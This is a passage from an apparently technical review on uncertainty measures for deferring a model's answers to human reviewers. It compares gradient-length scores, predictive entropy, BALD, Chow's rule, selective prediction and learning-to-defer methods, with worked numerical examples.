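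They then replace the covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all parameters as independent and equally uncertain. This leaves only $\lVert g \rVert^2$, which takes a single backward pass to compute.

This $g$ is the gradient of the probability, whereas EGL uses the gradient of its logarithm. The difference is smaller than it looks, because $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$. Substituting this into the definition of the original, unsquared EGL gives

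$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = \sum_y \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x) \rVert.$$

If the identity matrix is a good stand-in for the covariance, each term is proportional to the standard deviation of one label's probability across the posterior. EGL would then estimate from a single pass what Leibig and colleagues measured with repeated dropout passes. The squared form of EGL can't be interpreted this way because squaring leaves a factor of $1/p(y \mid x)$ in each term, which gives unlikely labels extra weight.

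One argument for the identity is that it doesn't require training data. Developers of language models rarely release theirs, so an outsider has to estimate the covariance from other text. Grünefeld and colleagues show that the choice of text can distort the result. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories, then estimated the covariance from posts about science, computers, recreation, or politics and religion. Each estimate understated uncertainty most on the subject it came from. They also compared each method's ranking of test posts with the ranking from an estimate based on all the subjects together. The identity matched that ranking more closely (a rank correlation of 0.979) than any single-subject estimate did (0.920 to 0.962), though a representative sample did slightly better (0.984).

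The comparison somewhat favours the identity, because the reference was already the identity in most directions. The comparison covered the 15,380 parameters of the last layer, but the reference estimate came from at most about a thousand posts, added to a prior that treated all parameters alike. The practical argument is also weak for a company that trained its own model and still has the data.

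In a large network, the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. To invert the matrix of curvatures, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, and this constant determines the result in the flat directions. The inverse then approaches a multiple of the identity. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, has a similar effect because it is equivalent to a prior that treats all parameters alike.

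But the few sharp directions may be the ones that matter for deferral. They are sharp because the training data constrained the model's parameters along them, so the gradients of familiar inputs should lie mostly along them, while the gradients of unfamiliar inputs may lie elsewhere. A covariance close to the identity in 99% of directions could still separate the two kinds of input through the remaining 1%. Grünefeld and colleagues partly answer this by noting that gradient descent itself tends to shrink the gradients of examples the model has learned well. The length of the gradient would then indicate familiarity without the covariance. This is the original intuition behind EGL, and it needs testing on unfamiliar inputs.

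Their tests on small artificial problems are fairly encouraging. They compared $\lVert g \rVert^2$ with the variance from a careful simulation of the posterior. For classification, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and using the curvature instead of the identity barely improved it. For regression on a curved line, the identity did clearly worse than the curvature, at 0.81 against 0.97. The correlation also dipped in medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. Another test, with up to 67 million parameters, found rank correlations above 0.96, but its reference method assumed independent parameters, which is one of the two assumptions behind using the identity.

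None of this shows that the score finds errors, and on language models the gradient score alone was close to chance at predicting whether an answer was correct. The score also has no natural unit. Replacing the covariance with the identity drops an unknown constant that differs between models, so an operator would have to choose a new deferral threshold for each model.

### Changing the answers instead of the parameters

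A large change in the parameters may hardly alter what the model predicts. Freytag, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Selecting Influential Examples*, therefore proposed measuring the expected change in the model's outputs, averaged over the data. Käding, Rodner and colleagues (2016), in *Active and Continuous Exploration with Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to neural networks. They approximate the effect of a label for $x$ on the output $f$ for another input $x_*$ by multiplying two gradients:

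$$\lVert \nabla_\theta f(x_*)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x, y) \rVert_1.$$

The product is large only if the label would change parameters that the other output depends on. The experiments used small photographs and started with a network that could recognize 10 classes, with another 10 still to be discovered. In almost every round, the method led to higher accuracy than random selection or scores based on the model's confidence.

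For choosing training data this is a sensible correction. In deferral it has the same drawback as EPIG, a low score for odd inputs. An operator could avoid this by measuring the change only on the input under review. If the model took one small step on the label, the probability of that label would rise, and the expected rise is proportional to

$$\sum_y \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x) \rVert^2.$$

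This is Grünefeld and colleagues' score summed over the labels. It suits deferral better than the change in parameters, since it concerns the answer somebody is waiting for. D would still score close to zero, because small changes in the last layer of a very confident model barely change its probabilities.

### Opposite predictions for unfamiliar inputs

All these scores depend on the model's own probabilities, which is their weak point. Two papers on OOD detection removed this dependence by using an artificial target that treats every class alike, but they predicted opposite results.

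Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar inputs to produce longer gradients in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020). They imagine a network trained on dogs and horses that has to learn the label "car". If the picture with that label shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only has to connect them to the new label. If the picture is unlike any in its training data, the network would also have to learn new features, which should take a larger update. Igoe and colleagues call this reasoning the feature-extraction hypothesis. In practice, Lee and AlRegib used a target that marks an image as belonging to all the classes, and computed the gradient in every layer.

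A network trained on handwritten digits had much longer gradients for photographs and house numbers than for digits. Lee and AlRegib then trained a small detector on the gradient lengths from each layer. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the detector picked out house numbers with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 88.3% when using the probability of the top class. On photographs from another collection, its AUROC was 93.2%, below the 99.7% of the best competing method. It also detected blurred or noisy images, although it performed at chance on traffic signs with the mildest noise.

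But the detector was trained on gradients from the same unfamiliar datasets it was later tested on. It could have learned any pattern that separated the two sources, even if unfamiliar images didn't have longer gradients. An operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't train a detector this way. The experiment on digits avoids this problem because it compared gradient lengths directly, but photographs are far more complex than digits.

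Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected shorter gradients on unfamiliar inputs. Their score, GradNorm, uses a target that gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. A confident prediction is far from this target, so moving it there takes a large update. If the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, they should need smaller ones. In the last-layer derivation, the new target simply replaces the label, and the norm becomes

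$$\mathrm{GradNorm}(x) = \lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_k \left| p_k - \tfrac{1}{C} \right|.$$

Here both factors should be smaller for an unfamiliar input. In a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Huang and colleagues found that feature norms were smaller for images from outside those classes. In detecting such images, the feature norm alone averaged an AUROC of 74.7%, the sum over classes 81.7%, and their product 86.3%. The best competing method in the comparison reached 82.7%. The advantage depended on the network. Within one family of models, GradNorm's AUROC fell from 84.6% to 78.9% as the networks got wider.

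These results are evidence against the feature-extraction hypothesis, at least for this kind of target. If unfamiliar images forced a network to learn new features, they should produce longer gradients in the early layers. But Huang and colleagues found that familiar images produced longer gradients in every part of the network they tried, and that the last layer alone separated the two kinds of image best. They also retrained Lee and AlRegib's detector with random noise in place of the real unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the retrained detector accepted about 15 percentage points more of the unfamiliar ones than GradNorm did.

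EGL falls between the two predictions. When Huang and colleagues used the model's top class as the label, which is closer to EGL, unfamiliar images had longer gradients than familiar ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The last-layer formula may explain this, because an unfamiliar input tends to spread the probabilities, which raises EGL, and to weaken the features, which lowers it. Input C, with a feature norm of 10 and a top probability of 0.95, scores 1.9. An unfamiliar input with a norm of 4 would match that score only if its top probability fell to about 0.86. If the model stayed more confident than that on such an input, multiplying by the feature norm would make EGL a worse guide than the probabilities alone.

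## The case for plain predictive uncertainty

If a model's predicted probabilities alone can be a better guide than expected gradient length (EGL), an operator may not need anything more. Supporters of this view argue that deferral doesn't require a measure of what the model hasn't learned, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the model lacked training data or the input was ambiguous. They conclude that reviewers should see the answers most likely to be wrong. A classifier already estimates the chance of error as one minus the probability of its top class.

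### Chow's rule

The classic argument goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and a review costs $c$ and always ends in the right answer. If the model's answer to input $x$ is wrong with probability $r(x)$, accepting it costs $r(x)$ on average and deferring it costs $c$. So the operator should defer when

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c.$$

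If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of $c = 0.1$, the operator should accept an answer with a top-class probability, or confidence, of 0.95. Such an answer is wrong 5% of the time, so accepting it has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the loss from a review. At 0.85 confidence, accepting has an expected loss of 0.15, so the operator should defer. With 1,000 inputs at each confidence level, following this rule gives a total expected loss of 150, while accepting everything or reviewing everything gives 200.

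*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for errors with unequal losses. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss exceeds the loss assigned to a review. Suppose missing a tumour has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.1, and the model gives a tumour a probability of 0.15. Answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.15, and answering "tumour" has one of 0.085. If the loss for a review is between these two values, the system should answer "tumour" without a review. It would have deferred if both errors had a loss of 1.

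The rule has no term for the cause of an error. On the four inputs from the earlier example, it defers both the coin flip A and the disputed input B, because the ensemble's average prediction is 0.5 / 0.5 on each. This gives a total loss of 1.25. Deferring only B, the one input with a positive BALD score, gives a total loss of 1.65. Both policies accept D, the confident mistake, which adds 1 to each total.

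Entropy and top-class probability rank inputs the same way when there are two classes. With more classes they can disagree, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes and zero for the rest, and another has 0.7 for its top class and 0.03 for each of ten others. The model is more likely to be wrong on the first input (0.4 against 0.3), but the second has higher entropy (1.30 nats against 0.67).

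If all errors are equally bad, the first of these inputs should go to the reviewer. Entropy suits an operator who uses the probabilities themselves, because it is the expected log loss under the model's own predictions. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove that ordering inputs by expected loss is the best policy, and recommend matching the score to the loss that matters. Matching them made a visible difference when they classified types of forest cover with an ensemble of decision trees. But in a later benchmark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that the choice of score made almost no difference for deferral.

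### Selective prediction

Chow's rule requires the user to set a cost for each review. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) starts from a target error rate instead. Its selective classifier combines a trained network with a function that accepts or rejects each input. The task is to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate on accepted inputs below the target, with a chosen level of confidence. The standard baseline is softmax response, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes as the first method of this kind. It accepts an input if the top-class probability exceeds a threshold.

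Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually lets in more errors. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the accepted answers against coverage. Here is the calculation for five answers, accepted in order of confidence:

| Confidence of the latest answer | Is it right? | Coverage | Error rate on accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
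| 0.90 | No | 60% | 33% |
| 0.80 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | No | 100% | 40% |

The average of the last column, about 0.20, is the area under the curve, and lower is better. An order that put both errors last would give 0.13, the best possible value, and a random order would give 0.40 on average.

This area depends on the model's accuracy as well as the order of its answers, so a more accurate model can get a better area even if its uncertainty score orders the answers less well. Paplhám and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the area so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one. The five answers above get 0.25 on this scale.

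### Simple scores against Bayesian ones

Early experiments gave little reason to spend more computation on elaborate measures of uncertainty. *SelectiveNet* (2019) found that softmax response and repeated dropout passes performed about equally well on photographs, as Geifman and El-Yaniv had reported in 2017. However, a network trained to abstain did better than both.

The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues repeats the comparison on a larger scale. It measures the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, so higher is better. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet, along with the AUROC for detecting images very different from the training data:

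| Method | Area, selective prediction | AUROC, OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 |

Of the 23 alternatives to the single network, six had a larger area, two tied with it and 15 had a smaller area. The ensemble's small lead may come partly from making fewer errors. Its lead in OOD detection is much larger, so an operator who mainly worries about unfamiliar inputs would have more reason to choose the ensemble.

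But the selective prediction benchmark ranked answers by total uncertainty wherever a method defined it, so the results don't compare entropy with BALD. They show only that one network's probabilities are nearly as useful as those from several.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) compares top-class probability with BALD by using each to rank the same four-member ensemble's answers on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test photographs in 100 classes. Without deferral, the ensemble was right on 85.1% of them. With a fifth deferred, accuracy on the rest was 94.2% using top-class probability and 92.4% using BALD. Reviewers of the 2,000 deferred photographs would therefore have seen about 1,026 of the 1,490 errors with top-class probability and 882 with BALD. The area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower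 is better, was 0.028 for top-class probability and 0.034 for BALD.

This result comes from a single run on one dataset, but a second kind of ensemble gave almost the same gap. Turkoglu and colleagues explain that errors on familiar kinds of image come from both ambiguity and ignorance, and BALD leaves out ambiguity.

A single network's confidence isn't always good enough. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) classifies brain tumours on MRI scans. Its confidence estimate from a single pass failed, but the entropy of predictions averaged over dropout passes still worked, with about 98% accuracy at 95% coverage. This supports using plain uncertainty as the score, though it also shows that good probabilities may require more than one pass.

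The simple scores also do well at choosing training examples, where the case for BALD should be strongest. Hofman and colleagues trained deep ensembles on a synthetic dataset with five classes. Accuracy averaged over the rounds of labelling was 85.7% when they chose examples by total uncertainty and 78.3% when they chose by BALD. A single network averaged 89.0% when they chose the examples where its top two probabilities were closest. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty and BALD tied for the ensembles. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful.

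Paplhám and colleagues tested an even stronger alternative, the model's true regret, on images with several human labels each. Entropy and other standard scores were generally better than true regret for choosing training examples. So an operator who wants one score for choosing both training examples and outputs to review has some reason to use plain predictive uncertainty.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

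Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly because the estimated probabilities had large errors. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 85% of the answers it gives with 0.85 confidence are right. Suppose instead that only 85% of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence are right. With $c = 0.1$, the rule accepts these answers at an average loss of 0.15, when the loss from reviewing them would have been 0.1.

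Gaps of this size do occur. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, on multiple-choice science questions from school exams. It got 84.7% right, with an expected calibration error of 13.4%. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98%. Averaging several models helps: an ensemble of three had an error of 9.9%, and one with 16 members that shared most of their parameters had 3.8%. (Free-form answers raise a further problem, since there is no fixed list of classes to spread the probability over.)

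The usual fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the softmax inputs $z_k$ by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled examples. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. In the brain-tumour study, the network was underconfident, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error from about 0.07 to about 0.02.

A single temperature cannot correct for unfamiliarity, though. Applying $T = 2$ to the four inputs lowers D's confidence from 0.99 to 0.91, so Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ still accepts it. C's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.81, so the rule now defers C unnecessarily. With two classes, no temperature can make D's confidence lower than C's, because temperature scaling preserves their order. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs an extreme case in which Chow's rule accepts every input that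 the best rule would reject. A temperature fitted on familiar data corrects the average overconfidence on that data, but it may not suit inputs from elsewhere.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change the confidence ranking of predictions, sometimes for the worse. At $T = 2$, the confidence of a 0.75 / 0.125 / 0.125 prediction drops to 0.55, below that of a 0.69 / 0.31 / 0 prediction, which drops to 0.60. This may be why temperature scaling reduced the single network's area on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914, even though it doesn't change which class the network picks. But it raised the AUROC for very different images from 0.779 to 0.803, so it can help on unfamiliar inputs.

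Supporters can reply that Chow's rule tolerates considerable miscalibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with two classes and $c = 0.2$, the decision depends only on whether the confidence is above or below 0.8. Mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 therefore doesn't change the decision. An operator with a fixed number of reviews only needs the scores to rank the outputs correctly. BALD doesn't solve the problem of confident mistakes either, since it gives D a score of zero.

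These are good replies as long as the inputs resemble those the operator used to set the threshold. After a move to a new hospital or a new kind of question, the operator needs fresh labels. Some should come from a random sample of accepted answers, because reviewing only the deferred cases will never uncover a confident mistake.

### Whether ambiguous inputs deserve a review

Chow's rule also assumes that a review gives the correct answer, which is doubtful for input A. A reviewer who sees only what the model saw will also be wrong half the time. Deferring A then has an expected loss of 0.6 (0.1 for the review and 0.5 for errors), compared with 0.5 for accepting the model's guess. The total for the four inputs rises from 1.25 to 1.75, which is worse than the 1.65 from sending only B, so supporters of BALD have a valid objection here.

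However, reviewers often have information that the model lacked. An insurance clerk who finds a claim form ambiguous can phone the claimant. A moderator may know that two users are friends, so that an apparent threat is a joke. Some cases, such as whether an unusual expense falls under a company's travel policy, have no right answer until somebody with the authority decides. The reviewer's advantage doesn't have to be large. At a review cost of 0.1, sending A is worthwhile if the reviewer gets such cases wrong less than 40% of the time.

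Risk–coverage curves can't settle this dispute, because they measure error only on the accepted answers. A score gets full credit for deferring an input on which the model can only guess, even if the reviewer can only guess too. The results from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet therefore show that plain uncertainty is good at finding errors, but not that it makes good use of reviewers.

The choice between ranking outputs by risk and ranking them by regret matters more when more of the model's risk comes from ambiguity. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found that regret made up 69% of the true risk under log loss, and that risk and regret ranked the photographs almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99), so a perfect estimate of either would give reviewers much the same queue.

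The results can change when a model learns how annotators' labels vary. On a small set of MRI images, networks trained with one label per image had a regret share of 48% and a correlation of 0.93. When Paplhám and colleagues instead trained the networks on the full spread of annotators' votes, the regret share fell to 5% and the correlation to 0.12. Those networks had little avoidable error left, so a queue ranked by risk would consist mostly of images on which annotators disagreed. Plain uncertainty may therefore work better for a mediocre model than for an excellent one, unless the reviewers know something the model doesn't.

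## The case for a separate deferral criterion

Supporters of a separate criterion make two arguments against using entropy, BALD or EGL for deferral. The first, a mathematical one, is that the best score for choosing training examples differs from the best score for withholding an answer, even for someone who knows every relevant probability. The second is that a review helps only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the model, and no score that describes only the model can establish that.

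### A different best score for each task

Paplhám and colleagues give the optimal score for each task that researchers use to test uncertainty estimates. The risk on input $x$ is $A(x) + E(x)$, where $A(x)$ is the aleatoric part and $E(x)$ is the regret.

The aim of selective prediction is to minimize the average risk of the accepted answers at a given coverage. The best score for choosing which answers to accept is the risk itself, because if the system accepted one input and rejected another with a lower risk, swapping the two would lower the average. The same argument shows that regret is the best score for a task called the epistemic reject option, which minimizes the average regret of the accepted answers.

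OOD detection doesn't take the model's errors into account. Suppose a detector may flag only a fixed share of familiar inputs. Flagging all inputs like $x$ uses up that allowance in proportion to the density $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ of familiar inputs there, and catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to their density $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. The detector therefore catches as many unfamiliar inputs as possible by flagging the inputs with the highest ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. This ratio can be as high for inputs the model handles perfectly as for inputs it gets wrong.

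In active learning, the usual aim is a low error after retraining. If the operator can buy only one label, the best score is the expected error reduction (EER). Write $R(\mathcal{D})$ for the average risk of a model trained on the labelled set $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\mathrm{EER}(x) = R(\mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(\mathcal{D} \cup \{(x,y)\})\big],$$

where $y$ follows the true label probabilities. Retraining can't change the aleatoric part of the risk, so EER is the expected fall in regret, averaged over all the inputs the model will meet.

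The EER can be far from the regret on $x$. Suppose a rare kind of input makes up 0.1% of cases and has a regret of 0.4, while a common kind makes up 10% and has a regret of 0.1. Labeling an input of either kind halves the regret on that kind and changes nothing else. The EER is then 0.0002 for the rare kind and 0.005 for the common one. Active learning should choose the common kind because its EER is 25 times as large, even though the model's avoidable error is four times as large on the rare kind.

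BALD is by definition the best score for a different aim, learning as much as possible about the model's parameters from one label.

| Task | Best score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Risk, $A(x) + E(x)$ | The current model's error on this input |
| Epistemic reject option | Regret, $E(x)$ | The avoidable part of that error |
| OOD detection | $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$ | Where the input came from |
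| One label, lowest error after retraining | EER | The retrained model's error on all inputs |
| One label, most information | BALD | The model's parameters |

The table is a weaker argument against BALD than against EER, because BALD also equals the expected regret under log loss. An operator who wants information for training and uses log loss in deployment could still justify using BALD for both purposes.

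### An example with no unknowns

To show how much the choice can matter, Paplhám and colleagues construct a problem in which they set the true curve, the noise and the distribution of training inputs. The model predicts a number from an input $x$ between 0.01 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. Near the left end, the curve oscillates quickly and has little noise. The noise grows towards the right, and its variance is nearly 3,000 times as large at $x = 1$ as at $x = 0.1$. Hardly any training inputs lie around $x = 0.4$. The model learns from 50 points, and each of the five scores then selects 20% of the range.

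Risk selects the noisy region, regret selects places where the fitted curve misses the true one, and the density ratio selects places with little training data. EER and BALD both select places where a label would help, though they tend to select different ones. The overlap figures in the paper convert to about 41% shared inputs between the risk and regret selections, at most about 2% between risk and any of the other three scores, and at most about 52% between any remaining pair.

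In this problem BALD has a simple form that explains why it differs from regret:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v(x)}{A(x)}\right).$$

Here $v(x)$ is the model's posterior variance for the height of the curve, which is also its expected regret under squared error. Suppose $v$ is 0.1 at both $x = 0.1$, where labels have little noise, and $x = 1$, where they are noisy. The expected regret is the same at both points, but BALD is 2.14 nats at the first and 0.01 nats at the second. This difference is sensible for training, because a noisy label reveals little about the curve. But the low score at $x = 1$ does not reduce the expected regret for someone who has to act on the prediction there.

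We chose an extreme example, so the overlap figures can't be used to predict what happens on real data. But the scores differ even though each one is exact, so the differences can't be due only to poor estimates of uncertainty.

### Limits on both risk and regret

An operator may want to accept as many answers as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of those answers below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, apart from complications with ties, the best rule accepts an input when

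$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between ½ and 1.

The proof puts a price on each limit, $\nu_r$ per unit of risk and $\nu_\gamma$ per unit of regret. Accepting an input uses up $A(x) + E(x)$ of the allowance for risk and $E(x)$ of the allowance for regret. Its total price is therefore

$$\nu_r\,A(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)\,E(x),$$

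and the system accepts the input if this is below the value of one more accepted answer. Regret counts towards both limits and ambiguity towards only one, so regret never gets the smaller weight. If only the limit on risk matters, $\nu_\gamma$ is zero, λ is ½ and the rule ranks inputs by risk. If only the limit on regret matters, λ is 1.

Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two pictures. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. Under log loss, $A$ is 0.69 nats and $E$ is zero. The second is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so $A$ is zero and $E$ is 0.60. Ranking by risk rejects the first picture before the second, and ranking by regret does the opposite. The order flips at a λ of about 0.54, where the weight on regret is only 16% of the weight on risk, so even a mild concern about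 avoidable error can change which picture a person sees.

In practice, an operator has to estimate $A$ and $E$, and in the paper's benchmark, weighting a method's two estimates usually did little better than using the best single one. Like risk–coverage curves, the theorem also leaves out what happens to the rejected inputs, and better estimates would not fix that.

### What a review is worth

To fill the gap, let $L(x)$ be the reviewer's expected loss on input $x$ and $c$ the cost of a review. Deferral pays when

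$$A(x) + E(x) - L(x) > c.$$

If the reviewer is always right, $L$ is zero and this is Chow's rule. If the reviewer does as well as the best possible predictor, $L$ equals $A$ and only the regret is left. If the reviewer resolves half of the ambiguity, $L = A/2$ and the benefit before costs is $A/2 + E$, which ranks inputs in the same order as the theorem's weighted sum with λ = ⅔.

So the dispute between plain uncertainty and BALD is partly about how good the reviewers are. Neither criterion accounts for a reviewer who does worse than the best predictor on ambiguous inputs. If $L = 1.5A$, for example, the benefit is $E - A/2$, so ambiguity is a reason not to send the case to the reviewer.

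Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate from data whether the model or the reviewer would do better on each input. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) presents learning to defer as a generalization of rejection learning, in which every rejected input carries the same penalty. It shows that the two are equivalent if the reviewer's loss is the same on every input. That loss can vary, as in the paper's example of a skin cancer model that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. An uncertainty score would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. Likewise, if the model is uncertain about a group of defendants and the judge is biased against them, they are better off with the model's answer.

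Suppose a team has 100 cases of each of two kinds, P and Q, and time to review only one kind. On P, the model is right 60% of the time and the reviewer 55%. On Q, the model is right 85% of the time and the reviewer 99%.

| Policy | Right on P | Right on Q | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 60 | 85 | 145 |
| Defer P, where the model is less certain | 55 | 85 | 140 |
| Defer Q, where the reviewer's advantage is larger | 60 | 99 | 159 |

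Deferring to a reviewer when the model is uncertain loses 5 percentage points on P and is worse than having no reviewer. Deferring based on a comparison of the model with the reviewer gains 14 points on Q.

Ranking by regret could lead to the same mistake, even if regret were measured perfectly. Suppose the best possible predictor would be right on 70% of P and 85% of Q, and the reviewer does so well on Q because of information the model doesn't receive. The model's regret is then 0.10 on P and zero on Q, so a queue ranked by regret also starts with P.

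The result depends on the reviewer being weak on the same kind of input as the model. If the reviewer were right 90% of the time on both kinds, deferring P would gain 30 points and deferring Q only 5, so choosing by uncertainty would have been correct without any data about the reviewer. The case for learning to defer is therefore strongest when the same inputs are hard for both people and models.

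### How to train the rule

Madras and colleagues train a network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of deferral $\pi(x)$. The training loss for each example is

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{model's loss} + \pi\times\text{reviewer's loss}.$$

If a wrong answer counts as 1, the average loss for Q is $0.15(1-\pi) + 0.01\pi$. This falls as $\pi$ rises, so training pushes the network towards deferral. For P, the average loss is $0.40(1-\pi) + 0.45\pi$, which rises with $\pi$.

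Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra class. If errors by the model and the reviewer are equally bad and a review costs nothing, the best rule defers when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. To learn it, they give the network's softmax one more output, $s_{\text{defer}}$, and minimize

$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

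where $y$ is the true label and $m$ is the reviewer's answer. The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second rewards probability on "defer" whenever the reviewer was right.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at values that make the comparison directly. If the reviewer is right with probability $a$, and label $k$ has a true probability of $\eta_k$, then

$$s_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+a}, \qquad s_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

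For P, if the model's 60% is the true probability of its top label, the output is 0.387 for that label and 0.355 for "defer", so the model answers. For Q, the outputs are 0.427 for the top label and 0.497 for "defer", so the case goes to the reviewer.

Mozannar and Sontag show that when a classifier is too simple for the whole task, it can help to train it together with the deferral rule. It seems simpler to train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare the two models' confidence. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, this fails because the reviewer is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a straight line can separate the classes only in the smaller group. A single line fitted to both groups fits neither well. A classifier trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller one.

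This advantage shrinks as the classifier gets more flexible. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They prove that, in the worst case, training separately adds at least $1/(d+1)$ to the error rate of the whole system, where $d$ is the classifier's VC dimension. For suitable families, the extra error is at most the VC dimension of the deferral rule divided by $d$. Their experiment on small photographs showed the same trend, with a simulated reviewer who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. Separate training did better than joint training when the reviewer had labelled only a small part of the data, because the classifier could still learn from all of it. An operator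 with a large pretrained model can probably train only the deferral rule.

### Data about the reviewer

The main practical obstacle is that all these methods need examples that include the input, the true answer, and the reviewer's answer. A hospital may be able to check a radiologist's opinion against a later biopsy, but where the reviewer's own judgment is the best available answer, there is nothing to measure errors against. A system already in use also collects reviewers' answers only on the cases it defers, so there is no data on how they would do on the rest. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that reviewers tend to make similar mistakes. This reduces the burden on each reviewer, but the pooled data doesn't capture how individual reviewers differ.

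Active learning can reduce the number of answers needed. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements:

1. Start with a set of candidate rules, each of which predicts from the input whether the reviewer will be wrong.
2. Find inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and ask the reviewer about some of them.
3. Discard every candidate that the answers contradict, and repeat.
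4. Use a surviving candidate to fill in the reviewer's likely errors on the rest of the data, then train the classifier and the deferral rule on the result.

This is close to the principle behind BALD, applied to a model of the reviewer. The number of reviewer answers the algorithm needs to bring the system's error below $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the paper's analysis of random selection. At a target error of 1%, the two differ by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

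Much of this factor comes from the assumptions. The guarantee for the algorithm requires that the input determines whether the reviewer errs, and that some available combination of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors. The analysis of random selection doesn't make all of these assumptions. Under them, random selection would need only about $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ answers, which cuts the factor to about 100. Real reviewers get tired and answer the same question differently on different days, so the saving would be smaller still. The paper's own test used a simulated reviewer whose errors all lay on one side of a point on a line, which is an ideal setting for the algorithm. There, the algorithm reached a similar error with fewer answers.

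### When inputs or reviewers change

A learned deferral rule estimates both the model's accuracy and the reviewer's from past cases, and either estimate can be wrong for new ones. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* warns that a badly fitted rule can jeopardize the whole system, and lets the rule flag cases where the decision to defer is uncertain. A change in the group of experts can also require substantial retraining, according to Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*. Their alternative finds the set of labels that remain plausible for an input, then picks the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

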